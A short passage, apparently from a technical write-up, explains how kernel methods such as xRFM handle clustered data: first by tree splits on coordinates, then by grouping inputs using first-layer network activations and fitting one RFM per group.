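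Kernels can therefore handle such data if another method groups the inputs first. The tree in xRFM does this when a split on a few directions separates the groups. In one example from the xRFM paper, the target depends on three coordinates when x_0 is positive and on three others when it is negative, and the tree splits on x_0 first. With K clusters marked by K separate coordinates, the true AGOP gives those coordinates no weight, so it is unclear whether the tree would find the right splits. Abedsoltan and colleagues instead grouped the inputs by the first-layer activations of a trained network and fitted one RFM to each group. These kernels came close to the ones fitted with the true cluster labels.
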